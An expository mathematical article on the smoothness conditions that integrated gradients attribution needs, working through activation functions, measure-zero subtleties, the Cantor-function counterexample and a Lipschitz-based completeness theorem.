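# Smoothness requirements for integrated gradients in neural networks

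## Integrated gradients and the kinds of smoothness it may need

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each input a number, called its attribution, that measures how much that input contributed to the output. IG computes the attributions from the network's derivatives, averaged along a straight line from a reference input to the input under study. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to networks for images, text and chemistry. Many networks lack a derivative at some points. Whether this causes problems depends on where those points lie and how the user wants to use the attributions.

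### The attribution problem

Here, a network is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, n = 10,000, and the returned number might be the score for the label "fireboat". A classifier returns a score for every label, but each attribution explains only one of those scores. The network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its graph has a corner at z = 0, where the slope switches from 0 to 1. Such a point, where a function is continuous but not differentiable, is called a kink.

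The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes and all other inputs are held fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives. The running example will be F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), a network small enough to work through by hand. Its partial derivatives are 2 and 1 where 2x₁ + x₂ > 1, and both are 0 where 2x₁ + x₂ < 1. Neither exists on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.

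The attribution problem is to determine which inputs mattered to F(x), and by how much. Attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause, so the input x is compared with a baseline x'. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Different baselines generally give different attributions, so an attribution means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

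### Why a single gradient is not enough

An obvious first method, taking the gradient at the input and perhaps multiplying it by the input values, can give no credit to an input that changed the output. The method roughly follows how people read the coefficients of a linear model. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of the failure with one input and one ReLU: F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. This function equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. The output therefore rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and only x can be responsible. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so x gets no credit.

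IG averages the slope over the path from 0 to 2. Each point on the path is 2t, where t runs from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for t below 1/2 and 0 for t above it, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The slope is undefined at t = 1/2, but a single point doesn't affect the integral.

The gradient fails here because the function levels off, not because it has a kink, and smooth functions that level off cause the same problem. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this problem in edge attribution patching, a fast way to estimate which connections inside a language model matter. Where the loss is locally flat, a single gradient underestimates the effect of changing an activation, and averaging gradients along a path reduces the error.

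F can also be constant along the whole path, and then IG returns zeros too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on attributing language-model outputs to words, counts this as a failure because a small step in some other direction might switch the ReLU on. But IG is meant to divide up the change in F from baseline to input, and here there is no change to divide. The objection seems to be more to that goal than to the method.

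### The formula, and other paths

Write t for the path parameter, the number from 0 to 1 that says how far along the path a point lies. The point x' + t(x − x') is the baseline at t = 0 and the input at t = 1. The IG attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt.

The attribution to input i is the average of the i-th partial derivative along the line, multiplied by how far that input moved. In the running example, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the point at t is (t, t). The quantity inside the ReLU is 3t − 1, which turns positive at t = 1/3. Both partial derivatives are 0 before that, then 2 and 1 over the remaining 2/3 of the path. So x₁ gets 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and x₂ gets 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. The total is 2, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0).

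Nothing forces the path to be straight. A path method takes any reasonably smooth curve γ(t) from x' to x and gives input i the attribution

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ'(t) dt,

where γᵢ'(t) is the speed at which input i moves. On the straight line that speed is the constant xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and the formula turns back into IG. The path makes a real difference. In the running example, raising x₁ to 1 first and x₂ afterwards gives attributions of 1 and 1. Raising x₂ first gives 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives 3/2 and 1/2, the Shapley-Shubik method. All of these add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley-Shubik on another small function and admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

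### What the axioms require

Much of the case for IG rests on axioms, which are properties that a sensible attribution method should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) begins with four axioms that are common in the literature.

- **Completeness:** the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'), so they account for the whole change in output.
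- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Doubling the output doubles every attribution.
- **Dummy:** an input that F does not depend on gets 0.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. A programmer can write max(x₁, x₂) directly or as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the choice should not show.

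Where the derivatives exist, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance follow almost immediately from the formula. The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, an input with no effect has derivative 0, and the gradient depends only on the function, not on how it is implemented. Completeness also needs the fundamental theorem of calculus along the path (integrating a rate of change gives the total change), which holds only under certain conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable "almost everywhere", a phrase that needs care.

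Sarpong and Commey call the axioms model-agnostic, reasoning that completeness is a theorem about IG, not a hypothesis about an architecture. This is slightly too strong, because the theorem makes an assumption about F that an architecture can violate. Lundstrom and colleagues showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) that the often repeated claim that only path methods satisfy these axioms also needs qualifying.

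### An older life in cost sharing

Economists had the formula long before deep learning. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, studied games with so many players that no single player is especially significant, and asked what taking part is worth to each. Their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, is the usual reference for what became the Aumann-Shapley rule. According to Tauman's survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to apply the theory, using it in 1978 to set telephone rates that shared the cost of the service among its users. In 1982 two groups restated the axioms in purely economic terms.

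Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, give a helpful way to picture the rule. A firm starts with zero output and increases the quantities of its several goods in fixed proportion until it reaches the final amounts a. At each small step, it charges each good its current marginal cost. The price of a good is the average of these marginal costs, ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (ta) dt, where F is now the cost function. The price times the quantity aᵢ is IG with a baseline of zero.

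The theorem that Samet and colleagues start from assumes continuously differentiable cost functions and shows that five axioms leave only this price rule. Mertens (1983), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, notes that the 1974 results depend on differentiability along the diagonal, which is the straight path. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, objects that typical cost functions are not differentiable. A firm that always picks the cheapest way to produce a bundle will switch production methods as quantities grow, and its cost function can have a kink at the switch.

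A ReLU network is similarly made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, so the same difficulty arises when the formula is applied to it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already applied cost-sharing methods to attribution, but multilinear functions are polynomials and have derivatives of every order. The 2017 paper applied the rule to networks without this smoothness.

### A ladder of smoothness

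"Smooth" can mean several things. The table goes from the strictest meaning to no smoothness at all, with an example function of one variable z for each level.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | near every point, F equals its own Taylor series | the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) |
| C2 | first and second partial derivatives exist and are continuous | ReLU(z)³ |
| C1 | first partial derivatives exist and are continuous | ReLU(z)² |
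| Lipschitz | F changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance between two inputs | ReLU(z) |
| Continuous | the value has no jumps, though the slope may grow without limit | √\|z\| |
| Discontinuous | the value itself jumps | the step function: 1 if z > 0, otherwise 0 |

Each example after the sigmoid fails the next stronger smoothness condition, and only at z = 0. ReLU(z)³ is zero on one side of that point and nonzero on the other, so no single Taylor series can match it on both sides. The second derivative of ReLU(z)² jumps from 0 to 2, and the first derivative of ReLU(z) also jumps. The graph of √|z| gets steeper without bound near z = 0, and the step function's value jumps there.

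A C1 function need not be Lipschitz over all of space. For example, the slope of z² grows without bound. But IG only uses the segment between x' and x, and a C1 function is always Lipschitz on a bounded segment like this one.

Functions whose gradient is Lipschitz form a class between C1 and C2. ReLU(z)² is in this class, but ReLU is not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, assume separately that the function is Lipschitz and that its gradient is Lipschitz. A ReLU network can satisfy the first assumption but not the second.

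### Measure zero and "almost everywhere"

A set of values of t has measure zero if intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover it. Any finite set has measure zero. In the plane, the definition uses area instead of length, so a line has measure zero, and in n dimensions it uses volume. A statement holds almost everywhere if the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Such exceptions do not affect an integral, which is why the missing slope at t = 1/2 did not change the earlier result.

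A function can have partial derivatives almost everywhere in input space and still lack them along the path that IG uses. In the running example, the kinks of F fill the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, which has no area, so F has partial derivatives almost everywhere in input space. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses that line at an isolated value, t = 1/3, so the derivatives also exist almost everywhere along the path. But if the baseline is (0, 1) and the input is (1/2, 0), the path runs along the kink, meaning that it stays on the kink for an interval of t. Here that interval is the whole path, so F has no derivative in x₁ or x₂ at any point IG would use.

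The formula therefore depends on whether the partial derivative exists along the path, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require that the values of t where it does not exist have measure zero. Myana and colleagues correctly note that the gradient of a ReLU network exists almost everywhere in input space, but this does not guarantee that it exists almost everywhere along a particular path.

### Hidden layers

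Researchers also apply IG inside a network to measure how much an intermediate value contributed. The network can be written as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H is everything up to some hidden layer and G is everything after it. If the straight path runs through the values of the hidden layer, only G appears in the integral, so only G has to be smooth. In the running example, G is the ReLU, with its kink at 0, when attributing to the sum 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, but it is the identity function, which is smooth, when attributing to the ReLU's output.

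*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three internal versions of IG, which don't all put the path in the same place. The paper's main experiments with IG use the version just explained. They vary a neuron's activation between its value on one sentence ("The parents") and its value on another ("The parent"), and integrate the derivative of the output score. The second version keeps the straight line at the network's input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a formula of this kind, where the line runs between the token embeddings of two inputs (the lists of numbers that represent their words). This version still needs only derivatives of G, but the hidden values follow the curve that H produces, including any corners. The third version, conductance, multiplies those derivatives by the rate at which the hidden value changes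 along the path, so it needs derivatives of H too. Arora and colleagues warn that internal versions need not satisfy the original axioms.

### Four separate questions

Asking whether a network is "smooth enough for IG" runs together four things that need different conditions.

Does the integral exist? The partial derivatives have to exist for almost every t along the path, and their integral has to be finite.

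Even when the integral exists, the attributions may not sum to the change in output. For the step function with baseline −1 and input 1, the slope is 0 at every t except one, so the integral exists and the attribution is 0, although the output rises by 1.

Training a network to produce particular attributions requires differentiating those attributions with respect to the network's weights. This means differentiating F a second time, and the second derivative of ReLU is 0 wherever it exists.

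Attributions are stable if a slight change of input changes them only slightly. Even an analytic function doesn't guarantee this, because stability also depends on the size of the Lipschitz constants. For example, sin(1000z)/1000 is analytic, but its slope swings from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003. Myana and colleagues prove a stability bound for their own variant of IG that depends on the Lipschitz constants of both the function and its gradient, which they regard as generally intractable to compute for deep networks.

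## How smooth each activation function is

Weighted sums are analytic, so any kink or jump in a network must come from an activation function or from an operation such as pooling or routing. Below, "slope" means the first derivative of an activation function and "curvature" means the second. The largest absolute slope is the function's Lipschitz constant. The largest absolute curvature is the Lipschitz constant of the slope, as long as the slope has no jumps.

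### Sigmoid, tanh and softplus

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) completes the square to rewrite this as 1/4 − (1/2 − σ(z))², which shows that the slope is at most 1/4, its value at z = 0. The curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)), which lies between about −0.0962 and 0.0962, according to Lederer (2021) in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*.

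Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(z), and its curvature is −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)). Each differentiation multiplies the result by another 2, so the largest slope is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the largest curvature is 8 × 0.0962, or about 0.770. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) gives the exact limit on the curvature, 4/(3√3).

Softplus with sharpness β is s_β(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, a rounded version of ReLU. Its slope is σ(βz), which rises from 0 to 1. Its curvature is βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), which peaks at β/4 when z = 0.

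All three functions are analytic.

### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU both multiply z by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with z. For GELU the factor is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z, so GELU(z) = zΦ(z). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) derives this formula as the average output of a unit that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs 0.

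The slope of GELU, zΦ(z), is Φ(z) + zφ(z) by the product rule, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the derivative of Φ. Since φ'(z) = −zφ(z), the curvature is (2 − z²)φ(z). The slope reaches its extremes where the curvature is zero, at z = ±√2. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025) calculate these extremes as about −0.129 and 1.129 in *Aggregation Buffer*. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) gives the third derivative as (z³ − 4z)φ(z). It is zero at 0 and ±2, so the curvature lies between −0.108 and 0.798.

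The GELU formula is worth checking before copying, because the survey *How important are activation functions in regression and classification?* (2022) misprints it as z(1 + erf(z/2)), which approaches 2z instead of z for large z. The correct form, given in *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), is z(1 + erf(z/√2))/2.

SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies its input by the sigmoid: SiLU(z) = zσ(z). *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues, 2024) gives its derivatives of every order. The slope is σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and the curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(2 + z(1 − 2σ(z))). Solved numerically, the slope ranges from about −0.100 at z ≈ −2.40 to about 1.100 at z ≈ 2.40, and the curvature ranges from about −0.037 to 0.5.

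Some software replaces GELU with zσ(1.702z), which takes less computation. This function equals SiLU(1.702z)/1.702, so it has the same slope range as SiLU. Its peak curvature is 0.851, compared with 0.798 for GELU. Both GELU and this replacement are analytic, but they differ slightly, so switching between them slightly changes a network's attributions.

### ELU, between C1 and C2

*Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (2015) introduced ELU, which equals z for z > 0 and α(e^z − 1) for z ≤ 0, where α is a positive parameter. Its slope is 1 for z > 0 and αe^z for z < 0. The latter tends to α as z approaches 0, so ELU has a kink at zero unless α = 1.

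With α = 1, the left and right slopes of ELU at 0 both equal 1, so the derivative exists and is continuous there, and ELU is C1. It is not C2, because the slope has no derivative at 0. The difference quotient of the slope is (e^h − 1)/h from the left, which tends to 1 as h shrinks to 0, but it is 0 from the right. The second derivative therefore jumps from 1 to 0.

*Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units* (2017) proposes a fix called CELU, which replaces the left branch with α(e^(z/α) − 1). The slope of that branch is e^(z/α), which reaches 1 at zero for every α. The curvature still jumps from 1/α to 0, so CELU is C1 but not C2. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks trained on deliberately perturbed inputs were more reliably robust with CELU than with ELU. That paper calls ELU with α = 1 "smooth", while Limmer and colleagues use the word for functions with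 continuous derivatives of every order, so it is worth checking which meaning a theorem assumes.

An activation function's graph can look smooth even when its second derivative is discontinuous. Softsign, z/(1 + |z|), has an S-shaped graph much like that of tanh, but according to Lederer's formulas, its second derivative jumps from 2 to −2 at zero.

### ReLU, leaky ReLU and max-pooling

ReLU is linear on each side of z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and its curvature is undefined. Leaky ReLU equals z for z > 0 and az otherwise, where a is a small constant, often 0.01. This equals az + (1 − a)ReLU(z), so leaky ReLU also has a kink at z = 0, where its slope jumps by 1 − a, or 0.99 when a = 0.01. Both functions are Lipschitz but not C1.

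Max-pooling takes the largest value in a group, for example among four neighbouring positions in an image. Its partial derivative is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the rest. It has a kink wherever two values tie for the largest. With two values,

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

The maximum of two numbers can be written using ReLU, as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. If a > b, the right-hand side is (a − b) + b = a. Otherwise it is 0 + b = b. Repeating this step gives the maximum of a larger group, since max(a, b, c) = max(max(a, b), c). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this identity to include max-pooling in their theory of networks built from analytic layers and ReLU layers. The theory also covers ELU, because ELU(z) = ReLU(z) + α(exp(−ReLU(−z)) − 1).

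### Why one ReLU layer is enough to spoil smoothness

A network applies one function to the output of another, so its smoothness follows from the chain rule. The derivative of f(g(z)) is f'(g(z))g'(z), which is continuous if f, g and their first derivatives are, so two C1 functions combine into a C1 function. Differentiating again gives f''(g(z))g'(z)² + f'(g(z))g''(z), which contains no derivative beyond the second, so two C2 functions combine into a C2 function. The same holds at every order. Combining Lipschitz functions also gives a Lipschitz function, whose constant is at most the product of theirs. Lee and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected layer by that of its activation function times the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector.

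A network is therefore at least as smooth as its least smooth part. Smooth layers elsewhere generally don't remove a kink. For example, adding a sigmoid to the running example gives σ(ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)). Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the partial derivative in x₁ is 0 until t = 1/3, where it jumps to 2 × σ'(0) = 1/2. The sigmoid shrinks the jump from 2 to 1/2, but the derivative is still discontinuous.

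Kinks can cancel. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, and the kinks of the two ReLUs in the ELU formula above cancel exactly when α = 1. In a network, though, this requires an exact match between weights, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce one.

### Softmax, layer normalisation and attention

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/Σⱼe^(zⱼ) that add up to 1. The denominator is never zero, so softmax is analytic. The derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own score zᵢ and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to another score zⱼ. Neither exceeds 1/4 in absolute value. Limmer and colleagues prove that no partial derivative of order n exceeds n!, which is a loose bound for small n.

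Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of values and divides by √(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small stabilising constant. A learned scaling and shift usually follow. The operation is analytic when ε > 0, because the quantity under the root stays positive, but it can jump when ε = 0. For two values x₁ and x₂, the first normalised value is d/√(d² + ε), where d = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Setting ε = 0 turns this into d/|d|, which jumps from −1 to 1 as d goes from negative to positive.

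In a transformer, attention lets each position in a text or image draw on the others. It multiplies vectors to get scores, applies softmax to the scores, and uses the results to take a weighted average of another set of vectors. Every step is analytic, but the products make the slope grow with the size of the inputs, so attention on its own is not Lipschitz over all of space, though it is Lipschitz on the bounded segment that IG uses. Limmer and colleagues conclude that a transformer with smooth activations and a positive ε has continuous derivatives of every order.

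### Parts that jump

JumpReLU outputs z when z is above a threshold θ > 0, and 0 otherwise, so its value jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold. Researchers use it in sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

Quantised activations save memory by rounding each value to one of a fixed set of levels. Their graph is a staircase, with slope 0 everywhere except at the jumps. This holds however small the steps are, so a quantised layer can closely approximate a smooth function and still have zero gradient at almost every point where IG evaluates it.

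Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks called experts. In hard top-k routing, a router scores the experts for each input and runs only the k with the highest scores. Experts with equal scores can have very different outputs, so the model's output can jump where scores tie. For example, if k = 1 and two experts that output 1 and 3 are tied, moving the input slightly across the tie can change the result from 1 to 3. Max-pooling also selects one candidate, but tied candidates have equal values, so only the slope jumps.

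The table summarizes these results. The last three columns show whether the partial derivatives are continuous along the path, whether the attributions sum to the change in output (completeness), and whether differentiating them is always valid. "Yes" means the property holds for every straight path in a network whose other parts are analytic. Completeness generally fails at a jump, as it did for the step function.

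| Part | Rung | Slope | Curvature | Continuous integrand | Completeness | Differentiable attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Analytic | 0 to 1/4 | ±0.096 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tanh | Analytic | 0 to 1 | ±0.770 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softplus | Analytic | 0 to 1 | 0 to β/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GELU | Analytic | −0.129 to 1.129 | −0.108 to 0.798 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SiLU | Analytic | −0.100 to 1.100 | −0.037 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
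| ELU, α = 1 | C1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, undefined at 0 | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| ELU, α ≠ 1 | Lipschitz | 0 to the larger of 1 and α | 0 to α, undefined at 0 | No | If the path only crosses kinks | Not guaranteed |
| ReLU | Lipschitz | 0 or 1 | 0, undefined at 0 | No | If the path only crosses kinks | Not guaranteed |
| Leaky ReLU | Lipschitz | a or 1 | 0, undefined at 0 | No | If the path only crosses kinks | Not guaranteed |
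| Max-pooling | Lipschitz | 0 or 1 | 0, undefined at ties | No | If the path only crosses kinks | Not guaranteed |
| Softmax | Analytic | ±1/4 | ±0.096 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer normalisation, ε > 0 | Analytic | at most 1/√ε in size | grows like 1/ε | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention | Analytic | grows with the inputs | grows with the inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JumpReLU, rounding, top-k routing | Discontinuous | undefined at jumps | undefined at jumps | No | Not if the path meets a jump | Not guaranteed |

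### Smooth does not mean gently curved

Softplus is analytic for every β, but with a large β it bends almost like ReLU. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 for every β, and β only sets how wide the bend is. The slope goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 4.4/β, which is 4.4 for β = 1 and 0.0044 for β = 1000. At β = 1000, the second derivative peaks at 250.

If this sharp softplus replaces ReLU in the running example, the partial derivative in x₁ at path parameter t becomes 2σ(1000(3t − 1)). It rises from 0.2 to 1.8 while t moves by about 0.0015. The integrand is continuous, as the table shows, but it would appear to jump on a plot. Softplus networks approach ReLU networks as β grows. This is useful in proofs, but it also means that a softplus network with large β behaves almost like a ReLU network, even though it is still formally smooth.

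Large weights have the same effect as a large β. Softplus with β = 1 applied to 100z equals 100 times softplus with β = 100 applied to z. GELU and SiLU behave similarly, so knowing the activation function isn't enough to tell how sharply a trained network bends.

Layer normalisation is analytic everywhere, but it can change very sharply near the baseline. In the two-value example, the slope with respect to d is 1/√ε at d = 0, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. If a network normalises its input directly, the baseline is all zeros and the input has variance 1, then with the same ε the normalised vector completes 95 per cent of its change in the first hundredth of the path.

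The worst case may also never occur. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* recommends computing bounds only over the values that reach each activation function. Tanh's curvature peaks at 0.770 but is at most 0.02 where z is above 3 or below −3.

### What current models use

Myana and colleagues tested their variant of IG on eleven image networks. The six in their main experiments show the range of activation functions in use. The vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU. EVA-02, also a vision transformer, and EfficientNet, a convolutional network, use SiLU. ResNet101, an older convolutional design, uses ReLU and is piecewise linear. MobileNetV4, designed for phones, mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

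In 2021 Lederer wrote that practitioners favoured ReLU over softplus because it takes less computation and nobody had clear evidence that softplus worked better. Myana and colleagues now call smooth activations the norm in modern architectures. Both claims can be true, because the smooth functions that displaced ReLU were GELU and SiLU rather than softplus. Myana and colleagues also say that their two Lipschitz assumptions, on the network and on its gradient, hold directly for the four smooth classifiers. Pixel values have a limited range, and any C2 function satisfies both assumptions on such a range. A smooth activation function does not guarantee them over all possible inputs, because a network that multiplies its internal values together can have slopes that grow without limit.

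Language models have also moved to smooth activation functions. *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI* (2024) notes that BERT, an early transformer for text, uses GELU. Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums a and b of the same inputs and outputs SiLU(a) × b. This function is analytic, though its slope with respect to a grows with b. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, uses SiLU in the same way, but it also routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so its output can jump when the routing changes even though its activation functions are all smooth.

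## When the integral exists and the attributions add up

For a C1 function, completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each can fail for different reasons when the function is less smooth, so it helps to write out the proof and note what each step assumes.

### The proof for C1 functions

For a baseline x' and an input x, let g(t) = F(x' + t(x − x')) be the output at path parameter t, so g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). The standard proof has three steps, which Sarpong and Commey write out in full.

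1. The chain rule gives g'(t) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + t(x − x')) × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ). Input i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and its effect on the output is that speed times its partial derivative. This step requires F to be differentiable at the point, meaning that a single linear function approximates F in every direction at once. Continuous partial derivatives guarantee this.
2. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives ∫₀¹ g'(t) dt = g(1) − g(0). The version taught in calculus courses requires g' to exist at every t and to be continuous. For a C1 function it does and is, because the formula in step 1 is a sum of continuous functions.
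3. The integral of the sum in step 1 equals the sum of the n separate integrals, and the i-th of these is IGᵢ. This requires each integral to exist and be finite. A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, so they all are.

Putting the steps together, ΣᵢIGᵢ = F(x) − F(x').

The attributions exist whenever the integrals in step 3 exist. Completeness also requires the other two steps, so a function can have well-defined attributions that add up to the wrong total.

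### The premise in the 2017 paper

ReLU networks are not C1, so Sundararajan and colleagues state their completeness proposition under a weaker premise, that F is differentiable "almost everywhere". In a footnote, they define this to mean that F is continuous everywhere and each partial derivative satisfies "Lebesgue's integrability condition", meaning its discontinuities form a set of measure zero. They add that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet this condition.

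A bounded function on an interval has a Riemann integral (the ordinary integral of calculus courses) exactly when its discontinuities have measure zero, which is Lebesgue's condition. This condition determines whether an integral exists (step 3), but not whether the integral of g' equals the change in g (step 2).

A second gap is that the footnote places its condition on input space, and the earlier example of a path along a kink showed that such a condition guarantees nothing about a particular path.

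### The Cantor function

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the proposition is false as stated. With only one input, it reduces to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which does not hold for every function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Their counterexample is the Cantor function.

The construction of the Cantor function starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The function equals 1/2 on the middle third, which leaves two intervals. It equals 1/4 on the middle third of the left one and 3/4 on the middle third of the right one. This repeats forever, with each new middle third getting a value halfway between the values on either side. The flat stretches have total length 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is 0 almost everywhere. But the function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, and all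 of the rise happens on the remaining points, which have measure zero.

If a network with one input computes this function, the attribution for baseline 0 and input 1 is (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 0 dt = 0, but the output changes by 1. The function still satisfies the premise in the footnote, because it is continuous and its derivative is 0 everywhere near each point outside the leftover set.

This example is well known in analysis. Carothers (2012), in *Differentiation*, uses it to show that a derivative must exist almost everywhere for the theorem to make sense, but that this is not enough for the theorem to hold. *Absolute Continuity and the Banach–Zaretsky Theorem* covers the general question of whether the theorem holds when the derivative exists almost everywhere and is integrable, and discusses the same function.

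No finite network of the kinds described earlier computes the Cantor function, but a ReLU network can compute any finite stage of its construction. After n stages, the function rises linearly on 2ⁿ short intervals with a total length of (2/3)ⁿ and a slope of (3/2)ⁿ. For n = 10, the slope is about 58 and the total length about 0.017. The attribution is 1, the correct value, at every stage and drops to 0 only in the limit, as the slope grows without bound. The counterexample therefore refutes the proposition, which lacks a condition limiting how steep F can get, but it doesn't cast doubt on IG for real networks.

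Besides being insufficient for completeness, the 2017 premise is unnecessary, because it excludes some functions that satisfy completeness. Volterra's function, for example, is differentiable everywhere with a bounded derivative, but the derivative is discontinuous on a set of positive measure and so has no Riemann integral. The derivative does have a Lebesgue integral, a more general kind that agrees with the Riemann integral whenever both exist, and this integral equals the change in the function.

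### A gradient theorem for Lipschitz functions

Lerma and Lucas correct the proposition with two conditions. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x') if F is Lipschitz on an open region of input space containing the path, and differentiable at x' + t(x − x') for almost every t between 0 and 1. They prove this for any smooth path, including the straight line.

Step 2 holds if F is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K, F changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. Between path parameters s and t, the input moves a distance of |t − s| times the length of the path. So g changes by at most L|t − s|, where L is K times that length, which makes g Lipschitz too.

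Every Lipschitz function on an interval is absolutely continuous. A function is absolutely continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the function changes by less than ε in total over any finite collection of separate intervals whose total length is below δ. For g, δ = ε/L works because the total change is at most L times the total length. The Cantor function is not absolutely continuous, because its whole rise of 1 takes place on the 2ⁿ intervals left after stage n of the Cantor set's construction, and their total length, (2/3)ⁿ, approaches 0 as n grows.

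For the Lebesgue integral, absolute continuity is necessary and sufficient for the fundamental theorem of calculus. An absolutely continuous function has a derivative almost everywhere, and the integral of that derivative equals the change in the function. Conversely, if a function equals its starting value plus the integral of its derivative up to each point of the interval, it is absolutely continuous.

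The other condition, differentiability along the path, justifies step 1. The chain rule now holds for almost every t instead of every t, and the exceptions don't affect the integral. Step 3 uses the Lipschitz condition again, which keeps every partial derivative between −K and K, so no attribution can be infinite.

The Lipschitz condition is stronger than necessary. The function √|z| is not Lipschitz, but it is absolutely continuous. With baseline 0 and input 1, its slope at t is 1/(2√t), which integrates to 1, the change in the function's value. But one can check the Lipschitz condition layer by layer without knowing the path. The theorem also covers attention, because U can be a bounded region around the segment.

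### Why differentiability along the path is a separate condition

Rademacher's theorem says that a Lipschitz function on an open region of input space is differentiable almost everywhere in that region. This does not make the second condition redundant, because the function can still be non-differentiable along an entire path. Lerma and Lucas give the example of max(x₁, x₂), which is Lipschitz but not differentiable at any point where x₁ = x₂. Every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) satisfies that equation.

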